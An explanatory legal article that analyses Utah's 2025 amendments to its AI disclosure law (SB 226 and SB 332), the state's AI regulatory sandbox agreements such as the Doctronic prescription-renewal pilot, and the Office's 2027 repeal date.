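# Utah's 2025 changes to its AI disclosure law: SB 226 and SB 332

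## The 2024 law and what it required

In 2025 Utah narrowed its 2024 law on when businesses must tell people they are dealing with an AI. SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), limited the duty to disclose mainly to cases where a customer asks and to "high-risk" interactions with licensed professionals. SB 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), postponed the repeal of the statute that created the state's AI office from May 2025 to July 2027.

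Both bills changed provisions enacted by SB 149 of 2024 (the 2024 act). The name Artificial Intelligence Policy Act formally belongs only to the chapter of SB 149 that created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, though lawyers and journalists usually use it for the whole bill. The disclosure duties were in a separate part, section 13-2-12 of the Utah Code. They concerned generative AI, meaning systems that compose their own answers instead of playing back prepared ones.

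### How SB 149 came about

The bill grew out of a task force that Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, both Republicans, assembled in June 2023. Its members were legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academics and state officials, including Margaret Busse, head of Utah's Department of Commerce. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the group's three goals were to foster innovation, protect citizens, and observe and learn. Cullimore and Moss then sponsored the bill in their chambers. ALEC, an organization that promotes model bills to state legislators, lists Cullimore as Senate majority assistant whip and Moss as House majority leader.

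The legislature passed S.B. 149 quickly. The text became public on January 25, 2024, the Senate passed it 26–0 on February 13, and the House passed it 73–0 on February 28. The roll calls in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) list every member who didn't vote as absent. Timestamps in the official bill history, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), show that the House took up and passed the bill in under seven minutes. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on March 13, and it took effect on May 1.

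Cullimore had described the bill as mild, telling a House committee on February 20, "In Utah, we believe government should have a light touch," according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Utah Legislature's slides for the House committee, divided disclosure into two rules. An AI tool would have to answer honestly when a consumer asked whether it was human, as with a text message from the retailer REI offering financing. It would have to disclose without being asked in "sensitive interactions", such as when a licensed mental health company's AI tool engages potential clients at a public school. The bill as passed kept the rule about honest answers but did not limit unprompted disclosure to sensitive interactions, and Cullimore came back a year later largely to fix that.

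Greenberg Traurig's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) called Utah the first state with a major statute on private companies' use of AI, but acknowledged that the statute was technically not the first US law on consumers' interactions with generative AI. An analysis on Mondaq found the disclosure requirements "not particularly novel" compared with existing state chatbot laws.

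### What section 13-2-12 required

The Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), in force from May 1, 2024 to May 7, 2025, opens by defining generative AI as an artificial system that is trained on data, interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication, and produces non-scripted outputs similar to a human's, with limited or no human oversight. The definition covered most of what a business would call an AI assistant. It excluded phone menus and bots with canned replies, because their outputs are scripted, and probably also excluded an email that an AI drafted and an employee checked before sending. The system did not have to imitate a person or even hold a conversation, so an AI-written text message reminding someone of an appointment could arguably qualify.

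The broadest duty was the on-request duty, which applied to anyone who had generative AI communicate with another person on a matter covered by "any act administered and enforced by the division". If the person asked, the user of the AI had to disclose, clearly and conspicuously, that the person was interacting with generative AI and not a human. An "act" here is a statute, and "the division" is Utah's Division of Consumer Protection (the Division), part of the Department of Commerce. The duty's reach therefore depended on the list of these statutes in another section of the code.

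Justia's *Consumer protection division established* (2023) sets out that list, which had 26 statutes on the day the 2024 act took effect. The broadest is the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act, which bans deceptive practices in consumer transactions generally. Others cover charity appeals, phone solicitation, health spas, ticket sales, pawnshops, home solar panels and online dating. The duty could therefore apply to a charity's fundraising bot as well as a shop's sales bot. The wording, "asked or prompted," did not require the person asking to be a consumer or specify how plainly they had to put the question.

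Anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation also had to "prominently disclose", without being asked, when a person was interacting with generative AI as part of those services. A regulated occupation was one that the Department of Commerce regulates and that requires a state license or certification. The notice had to be given aloud at the start of a spoken exchange, or by electronic message before a written one. The law blog Byte Back (2024) described the on-request duty as putting a business in a "reactive stance" and the up-front duty as an affirmative obligation. Under the same section, anyone who offered a regulated service through a chatbot still had to meet the occupation's requirements, including licensing.

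The up-front disclosure duty applied regardless of subject matter. The same wording covered a psychologist's bot discussing depression and a manicurist's bot discussing nail treatments.

Utah requires a license to cut, style or color hair for a living, under the Utah Legislature's *Cosmetology and Associated Professions Licensing Act* (2017). The application form, *Hair Design*, comes from the Utah Division of Occupational and Professional Licensing, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Hairdressing was therefore a regulated occupation, and on a broad reading of the section, a hairdresser's booking chatbot had to disclose that it was AI before a customer could ask it about appointments. Cullimore evidently saw this as a problem. In February 2025 he said the law was "a little broad" and too "onerous" for salons and barber shops. *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback 'onerous' AI regulation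 for these businesses* (Sollitt, 2025) reported his remarks and named scheduling platforms among the tools the law covered.

A salon owner could have argued that the up-front disclosure duty didn't cover AI used for booking, because booking comes before the service and is not part of it. The duty applied to AI used "in the provision of regulated services", and the licensing act defines hair design as a list of things people do to hair and hairpieces, with no mention of appointments. But each violation could bring a fine, so a one-line notice was cheaper than relying on that argument.

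The 2024 act required only people in licensed or state-certified occupations to disclose their use of AI without being asked. A furniture store, gym or ticket seller could run a chatbot without announcing it until someone asked. Summaries of the act commonly say that every business had to disclose its AI unasked. Sollitt, for instance, wrote that the law required any business regulated by the Division to disclose when customers were interacting with AI. IAPP described the distinction correctly, but said the up-front disclosure was also owed to people looking at AI-generated material. The enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), requires it only when people are interacting with the AI.

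Section 13-2-12 also barred a business that broke one of the Division's statutes from defending itself on the ground that generative AI had made the statement, committed the act or helped further the violation. The committee slides had given the example of a consultancy whose AI generates an advertisement that unlawfully uses a famous person's likeness. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* describes a more ordinary case, in which a home warranty company went back on a $3,000 payout that its chatbot had promised a customer, Robert Brown. The company paid after a KSL reporter intervened.

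It is less certain how much the no-defense rule would have helped Brown in a formal case. The rule removed one possible defense but did not create a new violation. The deceptive practices listed in the Consumer Sales Practices Act count only if the seller acts "knowingly or intentionally", and a company that did not know what its chatbot was promising might still have argued that it had done neither. SB 149 added a parallel provision to the criminal code, under which a person can be guilty of an offense committed with the aid of generative AI, or of one that the person intentionally prompted an AI to commit.

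The Division enforced the act. Its director could impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation, or the Division could go to court. A judge could order a business to stop, fine it up to $2,500 per violation, and make it pay the money it had received through the violation to the people it had injured. If the Division won, the court had to award it attorney fees, court costs and investigative fees. Violating an administrative or court order carried a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, a figure some summaries give as the general penalty. Customers could not sue under the act, as the law firm Davis Polk noted in *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025).

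The section did not define what counted as a single violation. If each undisclosed conversation counted as one, the maximum penalty for 100 of them would have been $250,000.

### The Office and its learning laboratory

The act also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) inside the Department of Commerce to learn what to regulate. IAPP described it as part of the Division of Consumer Protection, but the statute gives the Office its own director, whom the head of the Department appoints. The Office consults businesses and others on possible rules, and reports to a legislative committee before November 30 each year.

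The Office works mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program, a research program. The Office chooses a topic, studies it with companies, academics and other agencies, and recommends legislation. When the Office opened on July 8, 2024, Cox said this approach was needed because the legislature meets for only 45 days a year and AI changes faster than that. The first topic was generative AI in mental health care. TechBuzz News reported that Busse's opening questions included which chatbot activities should require a license.

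The Office can also offer companies temporary relief from existing rules through what the act calls a regulatory mitigation agreement. Zachary Boyd, its first director, explained in KSL's *'Trust in technology'* that a company may want to do something that is illegal under laws written 50 years ago, or whose legality is unclear. The Office and the relevant regulator can let it go ahead for a trial period and collect data, which the state then uses to write a permanent policy. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

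Under the 2024 text, an agreement could give a company time to correct a breach before any penalty, reduce its civil fines, and settle when it would owe users restitution. In exchange the company had to show:

- the technical expertise to develop and test the product responsibly;
- enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- potential consumer benefits that might outweigh the risks of looser enforcement;
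- a plan to monitor and minimize those risks;
- a test of suitably limited scale, scope and duration.

The agreement had to specify safeguards and limits on use, such as the number of users or the area. Every law that the agreement did not expressly waive or modify still applied, and the Office could remove a company at any time and for any reason. An agreement lasted at most 12 months and could be extended once for the same length of time. The current version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which includes amendments from 2026, allows two extensions.

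Jacey Skinner, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, told IAPP that Utah had set up similar "sandboxes" before, one for financial technology in 2019 and a general one in 2021, and that the financial one was slow to attract companies at first. The Office signed its first agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, which develops a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers (TechBuzz News, 2024). Such an app carries a legal risk because a supportive chat can turn into therapy, which requires a license. The agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to fix the problem if this happens, according to Digital Policy Alert, and requires a protocol for passing severe cases to a trusted adult.

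The legislature attached a repeal date to the Office's chapter: May 1, 2025, a year to the day after the act took effect.

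## How SB 226 narrowed the disclosure duties

The Office was due to lapse in May 2025 unless the legislature acted that winter. Cullimore used the same session to rewrite the disclosure duties. He introduced SB 226 on February 4 and explained it ten days later to the Senate Business and Labor Committee, where he complained that the 2024 act was "a little broad". He had in mind small businesses that don't handle sensitive information. He wanted to keep unprompted disclosure for financial, legal, medical and mental health services because "the consumer should know upfront that they're dealing with AI," as Sollitt reported. This was close to the rule in the 2024 committee slides.

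Sollitt's account of the hearing quotes no witness for or against the bill. The committee endorsed the bill 5–0, with three members not voting, according to its report to the Utah State Senate (2025).

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note S.B. 226* (2025), written about the first draft of the bill, estimated that extra investigations would cost the Department of Commerce $12,000 a year, and that the bill could bring "a small increase in the regulatory burden" for residents or businesses. The note also listed fines of up to $2,500 as a possible new cost, although the 2024 act already allowed them. The legislature's analysts seem to have counted the cost of the new duties without subtracting the cost of the old ones, so the note is weak evidence against Cullimore's account.

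### Drafts and votes

Cullimore replaced the bill's text twice before the committee voted. His first substitute, dated February 11, changed the definition of generative AI so that the system had to simulate human "conversation" instead of "communication", the word in the introduced draft. It also limited the up-front disclosure duty to interactions with people "receiving services".

The second substitute, dated February 14, made larger changes. The first draft classed any financial, legal, medical or mental health advice as high-risk. The substitute moved those four fields into a clause about personalized advice that a person could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions, where they became examples of such advice. If a pharmacist's bot told every visitor that antibiotics don't cure colds, the first draft would have covered it as medical advice. The substitute probably would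 not, because the advice isn't tailored to anyone.

The same substitute dropped the words "clearly and conspicuously" from the on-request duty and required the Division to consult the Office when making rules about disclosure. It also added a clause postponing the repeal date of the Office's chapter.

On February 25 Cullimore proposed another amendment to narrow the bill. It would have replaced advice that "could reasonably" be relied upon with advice that "is intended to be" relied upon. Under the "could reasonably" wording, a therapist's bot that gives detailed advice on medication is high-risk even if a line at the bottom of the screen tells patients not to rely on it. Under the proposed wording, the therapist could have pointed to that line as proof of her intent. The amendment would also have made the four fields a closed list rather than examples, and allowed the Division to add other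 high-risk uses only in regulated occupations.

None of this became law. LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226 Compare Versions* (2025), from a bill-tracking site, shows that the second substitute and the final bill have identical operative text. It is unclear whether senators rejected the amendment or Cullimore never moved it. He may have been too late, because LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0226* (2025) lists the bill as engrossed (its text finalized after passing a chamber) on February 24, the day before the amendment.

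The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the second substitute 7–0 on March 4, with three members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2025). The full House then passed it, and the chief clerk notified the Senate on March 7 (Utah House of Representatives, 2025). Governor Cox signed it on March 27, and the new duties took effect on May 7.

### The old and new duties compared

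SB 226 repealed section 13-2-12 and replaced it with a separate disclosure chapter. The Utah Legislature now publishes that chapter as Chapter 77, and its text differs from the bill Cox signed only in numbering and cross-references.

| | 2024 act (section 13-2-12) | SB 226 (disclosure chapter) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication | Designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer through the same means |
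| On-request duty: who owes it | Anyone who has generative AI interact with a person on a matter under one of the Division's statutes | A supplier that uses generative AI to interact with a person in connection with a consumer transaction |
| On-request duty: trigger | The person asks or prompts | The person makes a clear and unambiguous request |
| On-request duty: manner | Clearly and conspicuously | Not specified |
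| Up-front duty: who owes it | Anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation | An individual providing services in a regulated occupation |
| Up-front duty: trigger | Any interaction with generative AI in those services | A high-risk interaction in those services, with a person receiving them |
| Up-front duty: manner | Prominently: aloud at the start of a spoken exchange, by electronic message before a written one | Prominently: aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, in writing before a written one |
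| Safe harbor | None | Available if the AI identifies itself at the start and throughout |
| Rules on forms of disclosure | No provision | The Division may make them, in consultation with the Office |
| Fines | Up to $2,500 per violation; up to $5,000 for violating an order | The same |
| Link to the Consumer Sales Practices Act | None | A breach also violates section 13-11-4(1) |

SB 226 made its largest cut to the up-front disclosure duty, which now applies only when the service belongs to a regulated occupation and the interaction is high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* lists accountants, psychologists and nurses as examples of regulated occupations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stressed that high risk alone is not enough. Summaries that omit the occupation condition make the law look much broader than it is.

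SB 226 also changed the wording from anyone who provides a regulated service to "an individual" who does so. The chapter does not settle who owes the disclosure when a clinic, which is not an individual, runs its own chatbot and none of its licensed staff use it with patients. The clinic could argue that nobody does. The Division could reply that the staff still provide the service and that the bot is part of it.

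The new definition of AI removes some of the odder results of the 2024 act. For instance, it probably doesn't cover one-way appointment reminders, because they don't really simulate a conversation.

### What makes an interaction high-risk

An interaction is high-risk under the Utah Legislature's definition if it involves any one of the following:

- collecting sensitive personal information, including health, financial or biometric data;
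- giving personalized recommendations, advice or information that a person could reasonably rely on for significant personal decisions, including financial, legal, medical or mental health advice or services;
- any other use that the Division adds by rule.

The first item sets no minimum level of importance. A bot that asks one question about a patient's allergies collects health data, whatever it does with the answer. The chapter does not define "sensitive personal information" or any of the three kinds of data it lists. Because the list begins with "including", other kinds could count too.

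The second item requires more judgment because it depends on what a reasonable person would do with the advice. *AI Compliance Chart for Businesses*, a collection of worked cases from the law firm Knobbe Martens, describes a building contractor whose AI program helps a client choose window shades for a new house. The recommendations are personalized, but the firm thinks disclosure is probably unnecessary. Few people would call choosing window shades a significant personal decision. Disclosure would more likely be required if the program advised the client on whether she could afford the house.

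### The safe harbor

A business can avoid most of these questions by having its AI identify itself. The Division cannot bring an enforcement action over the disclosure duties if the AI clearly and conspicuously discloses, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant.

The disclosure must come from the AI. Knobbe Martens illustrates this with telehealth cases in which a doctor on a video call uses a program that listens to the patient and puts written recommendations on the patient's screen. If the doctor mentions the AI only when the patient asks halfway through, the notice comes too late. If the doctor mentions it aloud at the start, the notice is on time but in the wrong form, since a written interaction needs a written notice. If the doctor says nothing but the program labels itself as AI throughout, the safe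 harbor protects the doctor. It is odd that the law favors a permanent on-screen label over a conscientious explanation in person, but this makes compliance easy.

"Throughout" is the vaguest part of the rule. A label that stays at the top of a chat window would probably satisfy it. A phone bot can't display a label, and the chapter does not specify how often it must repeat the disclosure. The Division can make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify.

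A shop has no duty to volunteer that its bot is AI. If it labels the bot anyway, the safe harbor protects it even when the bot fails to recognize a customer's question about whether it is AI. The shop could lose that protection if the labeled bot told a customer it was human, because the bot would no longer be disclosing clearly throughout the interaction.

Read literally, the safe harbor also covers licensed professionals' duty to meet their occupation's requirements when they work through AI, because that duty is in the same section as the disclosure duties. This probably gives them little protection in practice. The chapter leaves other state laws intact, so a licensing board could still act against a professional whose bot broke the board's rules.

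### Fines, the no-defense rule and private lawsuits

SB 226 did not change the fines or the rule that a business cannot defend itself by blaming its AI. That rule covers every statute the Division enforces and is not limited to high-risk interactions, so it applies to salons as well as hospitals.

The new law may be stricter in one respect. Any breach of the disclosure chapter now counts as a violation of section 13-11-4(1), the general ban on deceptive practices in the Consumer Sales Practices Act. The 2024 act had no such link, and customers could not sue under it. The disclosure chapter does not expressly let them sue either, but it preserves other remedies under state law, and section 13-11-19 of the Consumer Sales Practices Act lets consumers sue for damages if they suffer a loss from a violation of that act. On a literal reading, a customer could therefore sue a business over an undisclosed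 chatbot.

A business could fairly reply that the legislature set out the Division's powers in detail, down to attorney fees, and could easily have mentioned private suits if it had meant to create them. A customer seeking damages would also have to show that she lost something because she didn't know she was talking to an AI, which would often be difficult. Still, the literal reading seems stronger, because the link to section 13-11-4(1) would otherwise add little to the powers the Division already has under the chapter.

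If such suits are possible, two details favor the customer. The safe harbor protects against "an enforcement action", which more naturally means a case brought by the state than by a customer. And the sentence that creates the link does not require intent, whereas the specific deceptive practices listed in the Consumer Sales Practices Act do.

### How the duties apply in practice

If a customer types "Is anyone there?" to a furniture store's chatbot that has not identified itself as AI, the question might have counted as a prompt under the 2024 act. Under SB 226 it is not a clear and unambiguous request, so the store does not have to disclose. If the customer then asks whether she is talking to a person or an AI, the store must disclose that it is AI and not a human, which it can do in an ordinary chat message. If the chatbot had answered her first question by claiming to be human, the store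 would not have breached the on-request duty, but the false claim might be a deceptive practice, and the store could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot made the claim.

The up-front duty still covers a therapist's intake bot that asks new patients about their symptoms and medication. This information is health data and the therapist works in a regulated occupation, so the therapist must give a written notice before the chat begins. The strongest counterargument is that someone filling in an intake form may not yet be a patient "receiving services", words added in the February 11 draft. That argument is weak if the bot's questions are the first step in assessing the patient. A separate 2025 law, HB 452, regulates mental health chatbots.

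Cullimore wanted to exempt the hairdresser's booking bot from the disclosure duties, and SB 226 mostly does. If the bot only offers times and takes names, it collects nothing sensitive and gives no significant advice, so the hairdresser doesn't have to disclose up front that it is AI. She must still disclose it if a customer clearly asks.

Card details make this less certain. A card number is financial data in the ordinary sense, so the interaction looks high-risk if the bot asks for one to hold an appointment. If the bot sends customers to a separate payment page, the AI never collects the number. A salon that takes cards in the chat has to argue, as it could under the 2024 act, that booking is not part of the regulated service. The salon's position is weaker still if the bot asks about allergies before a coloring appointment, because the answer is health data and bears directly on the licensed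 work.

Professionals usually owe no disclosure for AI that their clients don't interact with. In Knobbe Martens's example, an accountant has an AI prepare an audit and then gives it to a client. The client receives services but does not interact with the AI, so the up-front duty probably does not apply. The firm is less sure about a financial consultant who approves each of a chatbot's recommendations before the client sees it. The client does interact with the chatbot, but the consultant's review may take it outside the definition of generative AI, which covers only systems with "limited or no human oversight".

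The up-front disclosure duty depends heavily on whether a licensed professional is involved. Knobbe Martens describes a health wearable that uses AI to analyze a consumer's health data, answer questions and make recommendations, all of which is high-risk. If the consumer simply buys the device, nobody owes an up-front disclosure, because no individual in a regulated occupation is providing a service. If a doctor prescribes the same device to help with treatment, a disclosure may be due, depending on whether the patient's use of it at home is part of the doctor's services. The device could give both people identical advice, and the one without a doctor arguably needs the disclosure more. The seller may still have to answer honestly if a buyer asks whether they are interacting with AI.

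By contrast, Knobbe Martens thinks a bank whose web portal uses AI to answer questions about a client's account likely has to disclose the AI, because the conversation concerns the client's finances. This looks wrong if the firm means the up-front duty, because the bank is not an individual in an occupation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The firm's own reasoning about the wearable should also apply to the bank. If the bank has a duty, it is to disclose the AI when the client asks.

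Lawyers are the most surprising omission from the up-front disclosure duty. The definition of a high-risk interaction mentions legal advice, and Cullimore named it among the cases where consumers should know at the start that they are dealing with AI. But the duty covers only regulated occupations, which must be regulated by the Department of Commerce, and Utah's constitution puts the practice of law under the state Supreme Court. A law firm's chatbot could therefore take down the details of a divorce and advise on custody without the firm owing an up-front disclosure under SB 226. The words "legal advice" would still apply to other licensed professionals, such as an accountant whose bot advises clients on tax law. A law firm is probably a supplier, since it sells services to individuals, so it would have to disclose that its chatbot is not human only if a client asks.

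## SB 332 and the repeal date

SB 332 postponed the repeal of Title 13, Chapter 72 of the Utah Code (the Office chapter) by 26 months, from May 1, 2025 to July 1, 2027. Its only change was to one line of section 63I-2-213, which lists when provisions in Title 13 lapse. The disclosure duties have no end date.

Bills from the 2025 session ordinarily took effect on May 7, six days after the Office chapter was due to lapse, so an extension on that schedule would have come too late. SB 332 therefore provided that it would take effect as soon as the governor approved it, if two-thirds of all members elected to each house had voted for it. The bill dates from February 24 and became law on March 25, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The legislature has since treated the chapter as continuously in force. In 2026 it amended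 the chapter by working from the sections enacted in 2024, without enacting them again.

SB 226 contained the same extension. Cullimore added it on February 14, ten days before SB 332 appeared, and Cox signed SB 226 two days after he signed SB 332. Neither bill explains why the legislature passed the extension twice, and neither does Utah News Dispatch's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025), which calls SB 332 "a simple bill" and correctly reports that it keeps the Office in place until July 2027.

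### What the repeal date covers

Many summaries treat the repeal date as an expiry date for the disclosure law. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, described the 2024 act as a disclosure requirement and wrote that SB 332 kept its provisions in effect until July 2027. It also gave the old repeal date as May 7, 2025, which was the ordinary effective date of the new bills. The organization's chart, Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), groups SB 332 with SB 226 as bills that narrow the disclosure rules, although SB 332 has no text about disclosure.

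The repeal date has only ever applied to the Office chapter, Chapter 72 of Title 13. It is easy to assume that the date also covers the disclosure duties, because the Office chapter and the whole 2024 act commonly go by the same name. But the duties have never been in that chapter. They were in section 13-2-12, which was part of Chapter 2, and are now in Chapter 77. The Utah Legislature's current list, *Repeal dates* (2025), has only two entries, Chapter 72 and an unrelated act on private employers. The 2026 amendments to the Office chapter did not change that list. If the legislature had let the Office lapse in May 2025, Utah businesses would still have had to disclose their chatbots.

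The one small exception is for agreements between the Office and a company. These must specify any disclosures the company owes to consumers, and those disclosures depend on the Office chapter.

### The Office's agreements since 2025

The legislature had little evidence of the Office's performance when it extended the Office. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) listed one mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat, and described a survey of licensed professionals in which about 5% of therapists reported that AI had harmed clients. It also proposed rules for mental health AI, including a ban on selling clients' transcripts. Boyd later told Government Technology that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and communicating with it about safety and compliance. In 2025 the Office added an agreement with Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose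 specific dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

The agreement that drew national attention was with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. It ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the tool went live in December 2025. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported that the state announced the program in January 2026 as the first state-approved one in the country to let AI legally take part in medical decisions on renewals.

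Doctronic's AI can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician checks each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

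The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after Doctronic's tool had been live for about three months. The Office had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and the supervising clinicians as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of those measurements were due in later phases.

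On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. The state refused the next day. Boyd and the head of the state's professional licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the program was already operating at the standard of care. They reminded members that the board is advisory and complained that such letters should come only out of public meetings.

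The state responds convincingly about the first phase but says less about the later ones, which were presumably what worried the doctors. If a physician approves every decision an AI makes, the AI is fairly safe almost regardless of how good it is. The evidence that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires before removing that check matters more, and the Office did tighten this requirement. Originally, Doctronic could seek to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Office's FAQ, each group of medications now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, many renewals for one common type of drug could have helped move rarely prescribed drugs into lighter review. The Office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list.

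The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, described the early data more favorably. It reported that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system generally erred toward caution. The slides include no figures, and the outside evaluation of the data had only just begun. A March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* had called for independent evaluation and public reporting of results, and had noted how little evidence there was before the launch. TechRepublic describes that criticism in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an article about the Office's next prescribing agreement, with Legion Health.

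Legion's terms are more exact than Doctronic's original terms. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them before the pilot can proceed. Clinicians then review the next 1,000 after the fact, with a 99% threshold. Even at 99%, they could disagree with the AI on about ten renewals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the disagreements are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

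By October 2026 the Office had gone beyond renewals by authorizing Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne in adults and issue first prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that a physician would approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, after which the AI would prescribe on its own for 500 more, with physicians reviewing its decisions daily. The Office's FAQ gives a different schedule for such pilots, with two physicians approving each prescription at first and weekly reviews later. Two other new agreements, with August AI for prescription refills and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, had not yet led to live pilots.

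The Office can relax only state rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically allowed AI to handle prescriptions, and that Utah had waived "those requirements". But Utah cannot waive federal requirements, as the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology. The pilots therefore also depend on the US Food and Drug Administration, which has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

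### HB 320 and agreements that outlast the Office

In 2026 the legislature passed HB 320, which gave the Office more duties but did not extend the repeal date. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored the bill in the House and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. It passed the House 69–0 and the Senate 28–0. The governor signed it on March 18, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. It took effect on May 6.

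The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) created a second kind of agreement, the joint interpretation agreement, which clarifies how a law applies to a company's AI rather than relaxing the law for the company, as a mitigation agreement does. It could in principle settle some of the questions that SB 226 left open, such as whether a salon's booking bot that takes card numbers is part of the salon's licensed services. But the salon would need the Office and the relevant agency to sign, and if a customer sued, a court might not follow the agreement because the customer would not be a party to it.

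HB 320 also let courts, public schools, universities and local governments join agreements when their own rules are at issue. It required the Office to audit participants regularly, and it changed one of the program's purposes from encouraging the "development" of AI to encouraging its "responsible deployment". HB 320 allows a second extension, so an agreement can last three years. One signed on the day HB 320 took effect could run until May 2029, 22 months after the Office is due to end.

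Agreements could outlast the Office even before HB 320 widened this mismatch. When ElizaChat signed, the Office had five months left before its scheduled repeal, but an agreement could last a year. Doctronic's agreement could have run to October 2027 with the single extension then available, and could now run to October 2028. The Office's FAQ describes any continuation as the Office's decision and doesn't record one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the pilots it covered on October 9. By then, two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined the experiment.

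Nolla's pilot needs no extension to outlast the Office. It is due to end on October 5, 2027, three months after the repeal date.

### What would happen if the chapter lapsed

The Office chapter establishes the Office, its research program and its power to make agreements. In the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites two sections of that chapter as its authority to run the program and grant relief. Without those sections, nobody could sign or extend an agreement, and there would be no statutory duty to audit the companies.

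Existing agreements would probably stop protecting companies too. A company could argue that the state made a valid promise for a fixed term and that the licensing division, which also signed, still exists and can keep it. But an agency generally needs statutory authority to set a law aside, and the chapter expressly denies participants any expectation of a property right in taking part. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* says the ordinary rules apply in full when an agreement runs out. If the chapter lapsed, the same would probably happen sooner. Nolla might then have to withdraw an AI that prescribes by itself, or return each decision to a physician, partway through the trial.

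This is hard to reconcile with the state's case for the program. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Busse credited the Office with giving companies "the certainty necessary" to develop their products.

The disclosure duties would remain in force if the Office chapter were repealed, but their chapter would then refer to definitions that no longer existed. A court would probably keep using the old definitions, because otherwise it would weaken duties that the legislature chose not to repeal. The main definition, of generative AI, is in the disclosure chapter itself. The rulemaking clause is more of a problem, because it lets the Division make disclosure rules "in consultation with the office". A business that disliked a new rule could argue that, with no office to consult, the Division had no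 power to make it. The fines and the safe harbor would not change.

### The 2027 decision

The legislature has to act in its 2027 session to keep the Office. On April 16, 2026, legislative staff gave leaders a list of provisions due to lapse between April 2027 and April 2028. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) assigns most of them to committees for review but puts the Office chapter in a separate group headed "Provisions Repealed Without Review". The disclosure chapter is not on the list.

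Despite the heading, staff did not single out the Office for repeal. Utah keeps its repeal dates in two chapters, only one of which requires a committee review, and the Office's date has been in the other since 2024. The Office still has to send its annual report to a legislative committee. The disadvantage is that no committee has to consider whether the Office should continue, so a legislator has to raise the question.

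No extension bill was publicly known by early December 2026, but this means little so early, since the 2025 extension did not appear until mid-February. The Office's annual report was due before November 30, and no published copy had surfaced. The missing report matters more because the Office should by then have had about a year of Doctronic data, including any evidence of the benefits it could not yet show in the spring.

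An extension still seems more likely than not. No legislator voted against HB 320 on the floor of either house, and few legislatures would expand a program they meant to close 14 months later. The Office also has about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate, and it requested help with them in its slides for the medical board. The slides include several ideas for permanent rules, such as licensing medical AI somewhat as the state licenses physicians. If Utah adopted one of them, some companies would no longer need temporary agreements, but none was ready to replace the program in 2026.

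The July repeal date makes an extension easier to time than it was in 2025. Ordinary bills take effect in early May, about two months before the chapter lapses, so an extension passed in 2027 would not need a two-thirds vote to take effect in time.

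## Reactions and later AI laws in Utah and other states

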